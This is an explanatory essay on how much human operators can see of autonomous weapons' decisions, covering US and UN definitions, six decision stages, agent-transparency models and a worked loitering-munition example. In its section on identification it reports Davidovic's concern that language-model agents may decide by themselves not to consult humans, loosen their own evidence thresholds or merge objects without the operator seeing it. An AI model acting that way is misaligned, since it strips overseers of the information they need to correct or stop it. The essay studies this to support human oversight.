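# What human operators can see of the decisions an autonomous weapon makes

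## What is an autonomous weapon, and what are the stages of its decisions?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by that person. Some are old and simple. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) lists landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radar) among those that armed forces have used for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself, dates from the early 1990s. Newer weapons use artificial intelligence to recognise what they attack. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence can carry out a whole attack without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*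 discusses both drones.

The operator of an autonomous weapon is the trained person who activates it, supervises it or can stop it. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. The operator therefore depends on whatever information the system sends back. Militaries, engineers and diplomats have all had to consider how much of the weapon's working the operator needs to see, though they usually describe the question in different terms.

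### Two official definitions

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that American forces work under, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The directive's glossary treats selection as identifying a target for attack, so "select" covers both working out what an object is and choosing to strike it. This wording may change, because in 2026 the White House issued a memorandum telling the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

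The United Nations wording separates the two jobs. It was drafted by the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The version the group adopted by consensus in September 2026 keeps the three verbs and, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, applies to systems "capable of" doing these things with loss of life as the result. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that "capable of" governs the whole description, so it covers systems based on what they can do, regardless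 of their purpose or primary function. The text is not binding. A review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether that instrument will be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

Both definitions are very broad, and Lundgren and Wood think they are too broad for most purposes, since a mine and an AI-guided drone raise different problems. Narrower definitions also have drawbacks. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had none. A broad definition is more useful for studying what operators can see, because a person may find a simple machine as hard to follow as a sophisticated one. Read strictly, though, a weapon that "can" select and engage targets stops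 being autonomous when it breaks down. Lundgren and Wood therefore add "if properly functioning", so that the definition still covers faulty weapons, which most need watching.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised and advisory systems

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person picks the target. The US directive lets the machine do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones the operator has chosen, timing the shot and steering the weapon in its last seconds. Even a "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous, provided its crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the targets they chose.

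Under the directive, an operator can choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, without picking out each object individually, but a model of tank is too general. The UN experts reached a similar position. Their chair recorded that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined; if people name only a class and the system chooses within it, the weapon remains autonomous.

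That boundary does not always hold. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. Ireland raised the same worry in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session's debates. Ireland said the operator's original assessment degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Bangladesh wanted the text to read "group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each one. The objection is strong, because a machine that has to work out which tanks were in the formation is identifying and selecting targets, however it is officially described.

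In the American classification, an operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. It chooses and attacks targets without needing the operator's consent, but the operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. People often describe this arrangement as a human "on the loop" and the semi-autonomous one as a human "in the loop".

The same hardware may or may not count as an autonomous weapon, depending on the operator's role. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack. Nobody could tell from the airframe which arrangement applied. After the Turkish Kargu-2 was used in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, still disputes.

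Targeting software that only advises people is not a weapon, and the US directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Such software may sift surveillance data and propose targets, but a person decides what to do with the list and somebody fires a separate weapon. The distinction depends on a person making that decision. If the software sent its list straight to a missile battery that fired at those targets, the software and the battery would together identify, select and engage them. The UN wording, which refers to a combination of weapons and components, seems broad enough to cover the two together.

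### The six stages

A "decision" here is a step at which the system's output determines what happens next. The word does not imply that the machine deliberates. For example, a drone called a loitering munition might be sent to attack armoured vehicles, circling over an area until it finds something to dive on.

**Set-up** comes before activation. People use intelligence, orders and legal limits to set parameters for which types of target the munition may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times.

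**Detection** turns raw signals from cameras, radar or radio receivers into a list of objects and their positions. At this stage the system has recorded, for example, that an object is at the edge of a wood, but not what the object is.

During **identification**, the weapon compares data on each object, such as its shape, heat or movement, with stored signatures, or runs the data through a trained model. It then gives the object a label, often with a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.87".

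During **selection**, the weapon applies the limits from set-up to the labelled objects and chooses one to attack, or none. A correctly labelled vehicle may still be an unsuitable target because it is outside the permitted area, already burning, or parked beside a clinic.

During **engagement**, the weapon uses the chosen object and its position to aim, guide and detonate the munition. This stage includes the last abort point, the latest moment at which an order to stop can still prevent the weapon's effect. Once a munition is in its dive, the operator may have only a few seconds to abort, or no time at all.

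**Assessment** is the stage of judging, from sensor data collected after the strike, whether the attack worked and whether to attack again. A munition that destroys itself on impact needs a second drone or a human observer for this.

Throughout all six stages, the system also monitors its own power, sensors, radio link and mode. The US directive calls a system's status its "operating state". The mode can determine whether a label leads to any action. Lundgren and Wood give the example of missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance-only flight whose human overseers switch them to reconnaissance and strike. The picture on the screen might be the same before and after the switch, but afterward a wrong label could lead to a strike.

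Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, usually use fewer, broader stages. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits any automated task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser degree. Military planners use six steps for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

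| Stage | Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Military sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | no counterpart | no counterpart (earlier planning) |
| Detection | information acquisition | find |
| Identification | information analysis | fix |
| Selection | decision and action selection | target |
| Engagement | action implementation | engage |
| Assessment | a return to acquisition and analysis | assess |

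"Track" has no row because following an object continues from detection until the strike. The four-part model is useful mainly for its idea that each stage can have its own level of automation. A semi-autonomous weapon can have near-total automation in acquisition, analysis and implementation and still leave selection to a person, so an operator learns very little from hearing that a weapon is "highly automated". The model omits set-up, which is a serious omission for an autonomous weapon because people make choices during set-up that the machine later applies out of their sight.

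### Seeing, explaining, predicting and controlling

Visibility is the operator's ability to see, in time to use the information, what the system has sensed, what it has concluded, what it is about to do and why. It is easy to confuse with explainability, predictability and control. Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for a particular output in terms a person can check. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what the system will do in given circumstances, whether or not they can see its workings. Control is the power to limit what the system does or to stop it.

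The munition can have any one of these without the others. Suppose it sends back live video showing every label and upcoming attack, but the link carries no commands, and the labels come from a neural network whose behavior its own makers can't explain or predict. The operator can watch the munition select a school bus and dive at it, but can't stop it. The operator has only visibility, and even that is incomplete because the video doesn't show the grounds for the label.

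If the munition used several hundred written rules instead of a network and had no video, an engineer who recovered the memory card the next day could state exactly which rules led to the bus. The output would be explainable, but that would not have helped anyone during the flight, because nobody had foreseen that the rules would combine in that way and nobody could have called the munition back. A third version might have struck the right kind of vehicle in thousands of trials under the same conditions. People could predict it well even if it had no radio link and nobody understood its network. An operator with a cut-off switch but no screen has a lot of control, since she can end the flight at any moment, but she cannot tell when she should.

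Diplomats also treat the four as separate items. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the final UN text affirms the need for human control and judgement but drops references to predictability and explainability. In use, the four are harder to separate. Human Rights Watch argues elsewhere that an operator who does not understand how and why a system reaches its conclusions may be unable to scrutinise the targets it recommends, or to correct an error before force is used. If so, weak explainability reduces control even when the stop button works.

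### Who looks, and when

People can examine a weapon's decisions before activation, during operation or afterwards. Before activation, they can review test results, simulations and the set-up parameters. During operation, they can see whatever data the communications link transmits. Afterwards, they can read the event log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, internal conclusions, mode changes, commands and actions, if the system kept one and it survived. A review before activation can keep a bad mission from starting, and a log can help prevent future mistakes, but once the weapon is active, operators need a live view to know that an attack should be stopped.

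Operators, commanders and investigators need different information about an autonomous weapon's decisions. The operator has only seconds or minutes to see what the system has labelled, what it will attack next, and how long remains before the last abort point. The commander who authorises the weapon's use may never see that screen. Before giving the order, he needs to know how often identification fails in that terrain and weather, and how much harm the weapon could do within the permitted area and duration. After the attack, an investigator wants nearly everything, including raw sensor frames, rejected labels and the software version, most of which would overwhelm an operator during the attack. A display that shows the operator just enough and then discards the data may work well for her but leave the investigator with nothing to examine.

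## What does an operator need to see at each stage?

An operator who has less than a minute to stop an attack can take in only a few facts, so someone has to choose them in advance. There is little official guidance on how to do this. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, notes the lack of clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand the systems they use. Human-factors researchers have studied similar problems in cockpits and control rooms for decades, and their central concept is situation awareness.

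Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you well enough to act on it. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divides it into three levels. Perceiving means noticing the relevant objects and readings, understanding means working out what they mean together, and projecting means anticipating what will happen next. A driver perceives brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping, and projects that she will hit the car in front unless she brakes. If she misses the lights, she has no basis for understanding or projecting.

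Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, so each item added to a screen leaves the operator less attention for the items already there. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, reports that a later analysis by Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. That count leaves out any studies that did not find the link.

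The operator of an autonomous weapon has to follow both the scene on the ground and the weapon itself. She may see five vehicles clearly on her video and still not know which one the weapon is about to hit.

### The agent transparency model

In 2014 a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida applied Endsley's levels to the machine. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, use "agent" for a robot or program that pursues a goal with some independence. Under their model, its display should give the operator three kinds of information:

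- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and what it proposes to do. For a loitering munition this might be "attacking object 14".
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account, such as "radio signal matches a stored radar type; object is inside the permitted area".
- Level 3 covers the expected outcome, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in that forecast, such as "impact in 45 seconds, hit likely, position known to within 10 metres".

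Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on each other, the levels of the transparency model are separate kinds of information, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

That shortcut is risky for a weapon, because the plan and the forecast both depend on the label. If the munition mislabels a lorry as a radar, the screen will show an attack on a radar with a good chance of success, and nothing will look wrong. The operator needs at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the label, and the simplest is the picture or signal the label came from. The National Academies cite work by Endsley and by Christopher Wickens on the value of showing the raw data a system has used, which helps people notice its limits and biases.

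Chen and colleagues intend the model to help operators accept the machine's output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They say that more transparency should lower trust in an unreliable system. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), extended the model so that information also flows from the person to the machine. For instance, a munition's operator might know from an intelligence report that a building is in use as a clinic, but the munition can use that information only if she has a way to enter it.

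### Before launch

Suppose one operator supervises a loitering munition that will search a 5 km by 5 km square for up to 45 minutes. Its targets are mobile air-defence radars, which are mounted on lorries and guide anti-aircraft missiles. The munition has a camera and a radio receiver that detects radar transmissions. It does not require her approval to attack, but she can abort the attack. A reconnaissance drone flies overhead, and a second munition waits on its launcher. The speeds, times and error rates below are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

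During set-up, the operator needs to see the limits stored in the munition, including any places it must not strike. These may differ from the ones she typed or the ones in her orders. The search area should appear on a map. An error of three minutes of latitude would move the square about 5.6 km, so that none of it overlapped the intended ground. That mistake is obvious on a map but easy to miss in a row of coordinates, where only one digit is wrong. Checking the stored limits would also expose a target list left over from the previous mission. She can then correct the entry or refuse to launch.

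Armies already use a similar check with people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe confirmation briefings, in which subordinate commanders repeat the mission and the commander's intent so that misunderstandings come out before anyone moves. The check takes a few minutes, at a stage when there is usually time for it. Its main weakness is that people who have done it many times stop reading.

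The operator should also see the conditions in which engineers tested the munition, next to the forecast for the search area. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings as the basis for choosing a weapon, limiting where it operates and predicting what it will do. If the trials were over dry farmland and the search area is now under snow, the operator can tell the commander, who may shrink the area or choose a different weapon.

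### Searching and labelling

The main danger at the detection stage is that the operator will mistake an empty map for empty ground. At 100 km/h, with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide, the munition needs ten passes and half an hour to cover the square once, without counting the turns. By then, its picture of the first strip is 30 minutes old. The operator therefore needs a map shaded by how recently the munition observed each part, along with the objects it has detected and the condition of both sensors. She could then see if it had missed a strip or if cloud had hidden a corner, and send it back for another pass. The shading takes little attention, whereas continuous video of the whole search would take a great deal, and she would stop watching it closely long before the half hour was up.

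Individual detections also go out of date. A radar lorry driving at 30 km/h travels a kilometre in two minutes and can cross the whole square in ten. Printing a time beside each object may not be enough. The 2018 paper describes an experiment in which a program advised people to reroute a convoy. Giving a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", helped when the participants knew little about the route. Performance fell again when the message also gave the time of the report, as "1 hour", possibly because people found it ambiguous. A circle that grows around the object's last known position, at the speed a lorry could drive, would show the operator how far the object could have moved.

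At the identification stage, the operator needs to see the label, the most likely alternative, a small image of the object and a note of which sensors support the label. For example, the system might label a television van with a satellite dish on its roof "air-defence radar, 0.87". The image would show a van, and the note would show that only the camera supports the label, since the receiver has picked up no radar signal. She could then reject the label or order a second look. Each check takes several seconds, which adds up quickly in a busy area.

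The score is the least helpful part of that display, because an operator who sees only "0.87" can't work out how many of the "radars" are likely to be lorries. Suppose the square contains two radars and 40 similarly shaped lorries, and the software correctly labels 90% of radars but mislabels 5% of lorries as radars. On average it will produce 1.8 correct radar labels and 2 false ones, so slightly more than half of its "radars" will be lorries, even though the error rates sound low.

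Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that wording also matters, because an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that a target is an enemy force than to a 5% probability that it is not. After reviewing the research, Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider ranges instead of single probabilities and to use graphics, though they admit that the literature is far from clear. They also recommend expressing military outcomes as the chance of mission success. That advice suits planning better than an abort decision, where the operator must notice that the target may be wrong. For that decision, she should see both the probability that the target is an enemy force and the probability that it is not.

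Designers easily forget the objects the munition has rejected. Its software discards almost everything it detects, such as buses and farmhouses, because it is searching for radars. But a rejected object may be a real radar under a camouflage net, and pilots may later fly into the area believing it is clear. Others may be people standing next to a target, who are irrelevant to the search but matter a great deal to the decision to attack. The operator could check the rejected objects if the map showed them as faint marks, with an image available on request. If the marks were as bright as those for suspected radars, she would have more than 40 symbols to look through.

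### Choosing and attacking

When the weapon selects a target, the operator needs to see the chosen object marked on a current picture that also shows who and what is nearby. She also needs the result of each check against the set-up limits. This information would help her notice a genuine radar that is still a bad target, such as one beside a clinic. She can veto the choice or mark the place as off limits. Looking takes time, and the radar may drive away or guide a missile while she does it.

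How much of the munition's reasoning this screen should show is debatable. Article 36, the British organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, said an operator must have information on why any specific object has been suggested as a target, as well as on the target area, the mission's objectives and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Trabucco objects to treating this list as a new standard because the law of armed conflict already requires such information, but an operator needs the information whichever rule requires it. For the munition, a short reason is enough, such as that the object matches a named radar type by both signal and shape. The operator rarely needs to know why the munition selected one genuine radar over another.

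During engagement, the most useful number is the time left before the last abort point. Suppose the munition reports its choice 30 seconds before it dives, the dive lasts 15 seconds, and it can no longer turn away in the final 5. That leaves 40 seconds, but if the video reaches the operator two seconds late and her command takes another second to arrive, she has only 37. A clock counting down to impact would start at 45, eight seconds more than she has.

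Along with that countdown, the operator needs to see the live aim point, the state of the radio link, and where the munition will go if she aborts. With these, she could see that the guidance had drifted from the radar to a passing tractor, or that the only place to divert to had people in it. This is the most demanding view to provide and to monitor. It requires continuous video and all of her attention, so she can't properly watch a second munition at the same time.

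She must also know what happens if she does nothing. In a scenario Trabucco imagines, a Reaper drone requests permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. Having received no answer, the drone attacks with one second left and kills six noncombatants. The supervised munition also attacks if the operator does nothing, and the screen should display that in words for as long as it is true.

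### After the strike

The munition has destroyed itself, so the assessment relies on the reconnaissance drone. The operator needs pictures from before and after the strike, the time of each, and a record of whether the radar's signal has stopped. She should also be told what the drone could not observe. Smoke can hide a miss, and a signal may stop because the crew switched the radar off. She needs these details to decide whether to hold fire, attack again or report that the strike hit something else. Otherwise she might launch the second munition at a wreck or report a working radar as destroyed. The drone has to stay over defended ground to collect the pictures, and she has to study them when she may already have another task.

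### Information that belongs to every stage

A display built around targets may leave out facts about the munition itself that matter from launch to impact. One is the munition's mode, for instance "search only" or "search and attack".

A sensor failure is harder to notice because the rest of the screen may look normal. If the radio receiver fails, the software can keep labelling lorries by shape. The display should report the failure and its consequence, for example "camera only, cannot confirm radar signals". Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to the Autonomous Squad Member, a small supply robot that travels with soldiers. The robot is supposed to notify the operator when it lacks the data to work out where it can shelter from enemy fire.

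Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest to show. The National Academies single out systems operating near their limits, especially those that cannot detect those limits. A network trained on summer images may label snow-covered lorries with high confidence. A partial remedy is to compare measurable conditions such as light, visibility, temperature and altitude with the ranges covered in testing, and to warn the operator when one falls outside its range. The warning would miss a new type of decoy on a clear day, but it does not depend on the classifier to detect its own errors.

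Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display shows more information, though the computer can take over some of the work, such as calculating likely outcomes. The table therefore lists the minimum the operator needs to see in the example, and the operator can call up anything else.

| Stage | Minimum the operator must see | Error it would expose | Action it makes possible | Cost of showing it |
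|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Stored limits, with the area on a map; tested conditions beside the forecast | Misplaced area, old target list, unsuitable weather | Correct the limits, shrink the area, refuse to launch | A few minutes; the check may become a routine |
| Detection | Map shaded by age of last look; detected objects | Unsearched ground, outdated positions | Order another pass; treat the area as not yet clear | Some clutter and radio capacity |
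| Identification | Label, likeliest alternative, image, supporting sensors; rejected objects marked faintly | Lorry labelled as a radar; radar dismissed | Reject the label, order a second look | Several seconds per object; scores are easy to misread |
| Selection | Chosen object in its surroundings; checks against the limits; brief reason | Genuine radar that is beside a clinic or already burning | Veto the target, mark a place as off limits | Delay, during which the radar may move or guide a missile |
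| Engagement | Live aim point, time to last abort point, link state, diversion point | Drift to another object; people arriving | Abort | Continuous video and her full attention |
| Assessment | Images before and after, with times; signal status; what remains unseen | Miss hidden by smoke; wrong object hit | Hold fire, attack again, report the error | The drone stays exposed; more to study |
| All stages | Mode, what happens if she does nothing, failed sensors, conditions outside testing | Attack mode on by mistake; labels resting on one sensor | Change mode, pause, end the mission | Permanent screen space; frequent warnings lose their effect |

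Even a display that showed everything in the table would not guarantee good supervision. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) writes that interfaces let operators monitor a system and take back control, but that using them well depends on the context, the design and the operator's training.

### Could a reliable weapon with clear limits be enough?

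Some researchers doubt that trained operators benefit much from seeing a machine's reasoning. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability is mostly valuable to the engineers who design systems and investigate those that behave in new and unwanted ways. He thinks the way people and machines work together matters far more for personnel who rely on a system in the field. He also warns that an explainable system may seem less likely to make mistakes than it is. He does not oppose explainable AI as such, but he thinks expectations of it are inflated. By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) calls for giving explainability a higher priority in targeting.

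Time pressure supports Wood's view. A National Academies committee reports that some researchers think soldiers in demanding situations will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system, so they should learn how it works in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. The committee expects that in fast operations people will rely on the live display to make decisions, and that explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next time. It also says that nobody yet knows enough about which information is most valuable in real time.

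Most of this is compatible with the table, which lists mainly positions, times, images and faults, and very little reasoning. An operator who can see that a "radar" is a television van doesn't need an explanation of the neural network. Wood's argument is a good reason not to fill the operator's screen with explanations, but a much weaker reason to remove the image.

A bolder version of the argument would also take away most of what the operator sees of the situation. The commander would choose a well-tested weapon, set tight limits and let it work. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Meaningful Human Command*. They think that "meaningful human control" assumes a micromanaging style, and that as robots become more autonomous people should command them through intent and constraints. Their model is mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what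 to achieve and letting them decide how. But they list monitoring the situation and its progress among the functions of mission command, so a commander who delegates in this way still expects reports.

Reliability and limits are also not enough on their own. A success rate from trials applies to the conditions of those trials, so somebody has to check that today's conditions are similar. The 5 km square limits where the munition can do harm, but a village may lie inside it, and traffic and people will move during the 45 minutes. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, argues that the people responsible for a weapon can keep it within the law only if they know enough about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and have enough ability to change that behaviour as circumstances change. A premise of meaningful human control, according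 to Madison and colleagues, is that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without awareness of what is happening, is not acceptable control.

Trabucco would extend human control to the weapon's design and the planning of the operation, partly because supervisors struggle to keep up with fast systems and to stay alert with slow ones. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* in effect replies that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. For the munition, Grounded Curiosity's argument is stronger, because nobody at the planning stage could have known that a bus would stop beside the radar.

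What an operator needs to see depends on the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose using the weapon's mission, the place where it operates and the way it performs its task to decide what kind of human control each use requires. By those criteria, the case for reliability and limits is strongest for a ship's defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second and first detected 6 km away arrives in 20 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in under 7, which is too little time for anyone to usefully study a label. Few other things fly low and fast straight at a ship, the gun's range is short, and the crew can leave it switched off until there is a threat.

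With very fast systems of this kind, the National Academies say, people are not expected to be able to step in before an error, although they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour. The crew therefore needs to see the gun's mode, the sector in which it may fire, any sensor fault and the position of friendly aircraft, but not the reasons for each shot. A device on a tank that shoots down incoming rockets is similar, as long as no infantry are close by.

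In some places, the munition's operator could need to see less, closer to what the gun's crew needs. Trabucco notes that much of the sea, and sparsely populated deserts and forests, pose less risk to civilians than a city. A sparse display might be acceptable over empty desert if the munition has a ten-minute limit and may attack only a target that is transmitting. Over farmland with 40 lorries in it, the operator needs the images. The gun's crew can also need to see more than usual. If they leave the gun in automatic mode while their own helicopter is returning to the ship, they can no longer assume that anything approaching fast is a missile, so they need to see what the gun is tracking.

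## Which stages matter most for oversight?

An operator can't watch every stage equally closely, so an army that pays for displays, sensors and training has to decide which errors to guard against first. There is no agreed order. Some diplomats and researchers want a person at the point where the weapon chooses and strikes a target. Others say this is too late, because the system has already classified the target. A few governments think careful limits set before launch can provide most of the oversight.

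### Four tests for ranking the stages

Four tests help compare the stages: how much harm an error causes, whether anyone can undo it, whether a person can detect it, and whether time remains to act. The first two show where errors matter, and the last two show how much an operator can do about them. An operator may be able to do little at a very dangerous stage, in which case protection has to come from testing, engineering or tighter limits.

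The table applies the tests to the loitering munition from the earlier example, which searches a 5 km square for radar lorries and reports its choice of target 30 seconds before it dives. The entries are rough judgements and would differ for another weapon.

| Stage | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person detect it? | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Can affect every attack on the mission | Yes, before launch | Easily on a map; a wrong assumption about who lives there is harder | Minutes or hours |
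| Detection | A radar or a bystander goes unnoticed | Yes, with another pass | Rarely, since nothing appears on the screen | Minutes |
| Identification | The wrong object becomes open to attack, perhaps repeatedly | Yes, until the last abort point | Only with an image or a second sensor | Seconds to minutes |
| Selection | Usually one wrong strike | Yes, until the last abort point | Often, if the surroundings are visible | About 37 seconds |
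| Engagement | One wrong strike | No, after the last abort point | Often, with live video | About 7 seconds from the start of the dive |
| Assessment | A second wrong strike or a false report | The strike, no; the next one, yes | Sometimes; smoke may hide the result | Minutes |

Errors in the early stages tend to affect more attacks. An outdated target list affects every attack on the mission, and a network that mistakes one television van for a radar will probably mistake the next one too. A late error, such as drifting guidance, spoils a single strike but leaves much less time to act. People who agree about the dangers can therefore still disagree about which stage a human should oversee.

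### Choosing and striking the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has long called selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

In 2018 Estonia and Finland told the UN experts that the most critical moment is the final interaction between a human and the weapon before it delivers force. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote them with approval in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* Selection and engagement rank high on the tests of harm and reversibility, because an earlier mistake hurts nobody until the weapon acts on it. The information available is also most recent at these stages.

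Some experiments support leaving the decision to release a weapon to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the researchers recommended leaving weapon release to the pilot. But they measured response times and tracking errors, which don't show whether a pilot would have noticed a wrong identification.

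Broader evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. Few of the original papers reported standard effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means results always ranked higher with more automation, and −1 means they always ranked lower.

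Routine performance generally improved with more automation (average tau +0.51 across 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11 experiments), although four of these experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

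The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which in a weapon is the step from identification to selection. In the six experiments that tested this shift, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues think that people who actively choose an action stay more aware of the situation than those who leave the choice to a machine. They recommend involving operators in choosing and carrying out actions wherever the ability to take over matters.

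The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks. It is a correlation between ranks, so it doesn't mean performance fell by 90%. The individual results also indicate that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

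The experiments also apply only partly to weapons, because people who have to take over after a complete breakdown know that something has gone wrong, whereas the munition's operator may not know that a target labelled "radar" is a lorry. The meta-analysis is a reasonable argument for letting her choose targets instead of watching the munition select them, but it gives much less reason to expect that she would notice a false label while choosing.

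The ICRC extends oversight beyond the critical functions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also asks for predictable and reliable identification, and for tests in realistic and variable conditions. The term "critical functions" is better understood as a description of what makes a weapon autonomous than as advice on where the operator should look.

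### Deciding what the target is

An operator who approves a target accepts every conclusion the system reached before showing it to her. The military calls the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) bases her argument on data fusion, the merging of camera feeds, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. She is concerned with agents that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools.

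Davidovic thinks that the abilities that make these agents attractive also push people out of the decision:

- An agent shows initiative when it sends another drone to look, or decides that it has enough evidence and needn't consult anyone.
- It interprets ambiguous material, including the rules about when to call a human.
- It breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change.
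- Its memory of past cases can alter how much confidence it requires. If shade changed the apparent colour of a vehicle last time, it may proceed this time on a weaker match.

In one example, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph and a camera measures 38 mph. An agent could reasonably attribute the difference to the sensors' different angles and delays, and conclude that both have seen the same vehicle. If there are really two vehicles, a missile launcher and a bus close behind it, the operator would see one symbol on her screen and approve an attack on it, with no sign that the agent had merged two objects.

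Davidovic compares the person who gives final approval to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. The officer's choice of evidence mainly explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic argues that a person who reasons over data selected by an agent likewise isn't exercising judgement in any substantial sense.

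The analogy also suggests a remedy, because a prosecutor who could open the police file might find the video. But it is unclear how well the analogy describes current weapons, because nobody outside the militaries knows how much they use such agents. Davidovic acknowledges this and notes that there is no public evidence that a language-model agent is central to Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

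Much depends on identification. Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets, and it flags 95% of the targets and 5% of everything else. That produces 19 true flags and 49 false ones, so only 28% of the flagged objects are targets.

If a reviewer with independent evidence, such as a clear image from another drone, keeps 90% of the true flags and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 17 true and 10 false flags remain. The share that are right rises to about 64%, which is a big improvement, but more than a third of the approved strikes would still hit the wrong object. The reviewer would also have rejected about two genuine targets, and would never see the one that the system missed among the 932 objects it didn't flag.

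A reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell true flags from false ones. If she approves everything, 28% of the approved objects are targets. If she rejects half the flags, she has to choose them at random, so on average 28% of the rest are still targets. An organisation chart would show a trained human reviewing every target whether or not she sees more than the label, but the difference in results comes entirely from what she can see. Her evidence also has to be independent of the software's in practice. If the rooftop dish that misled the software is also the most prominent feature of her image, she will reject fewer than 80% of the false flags.

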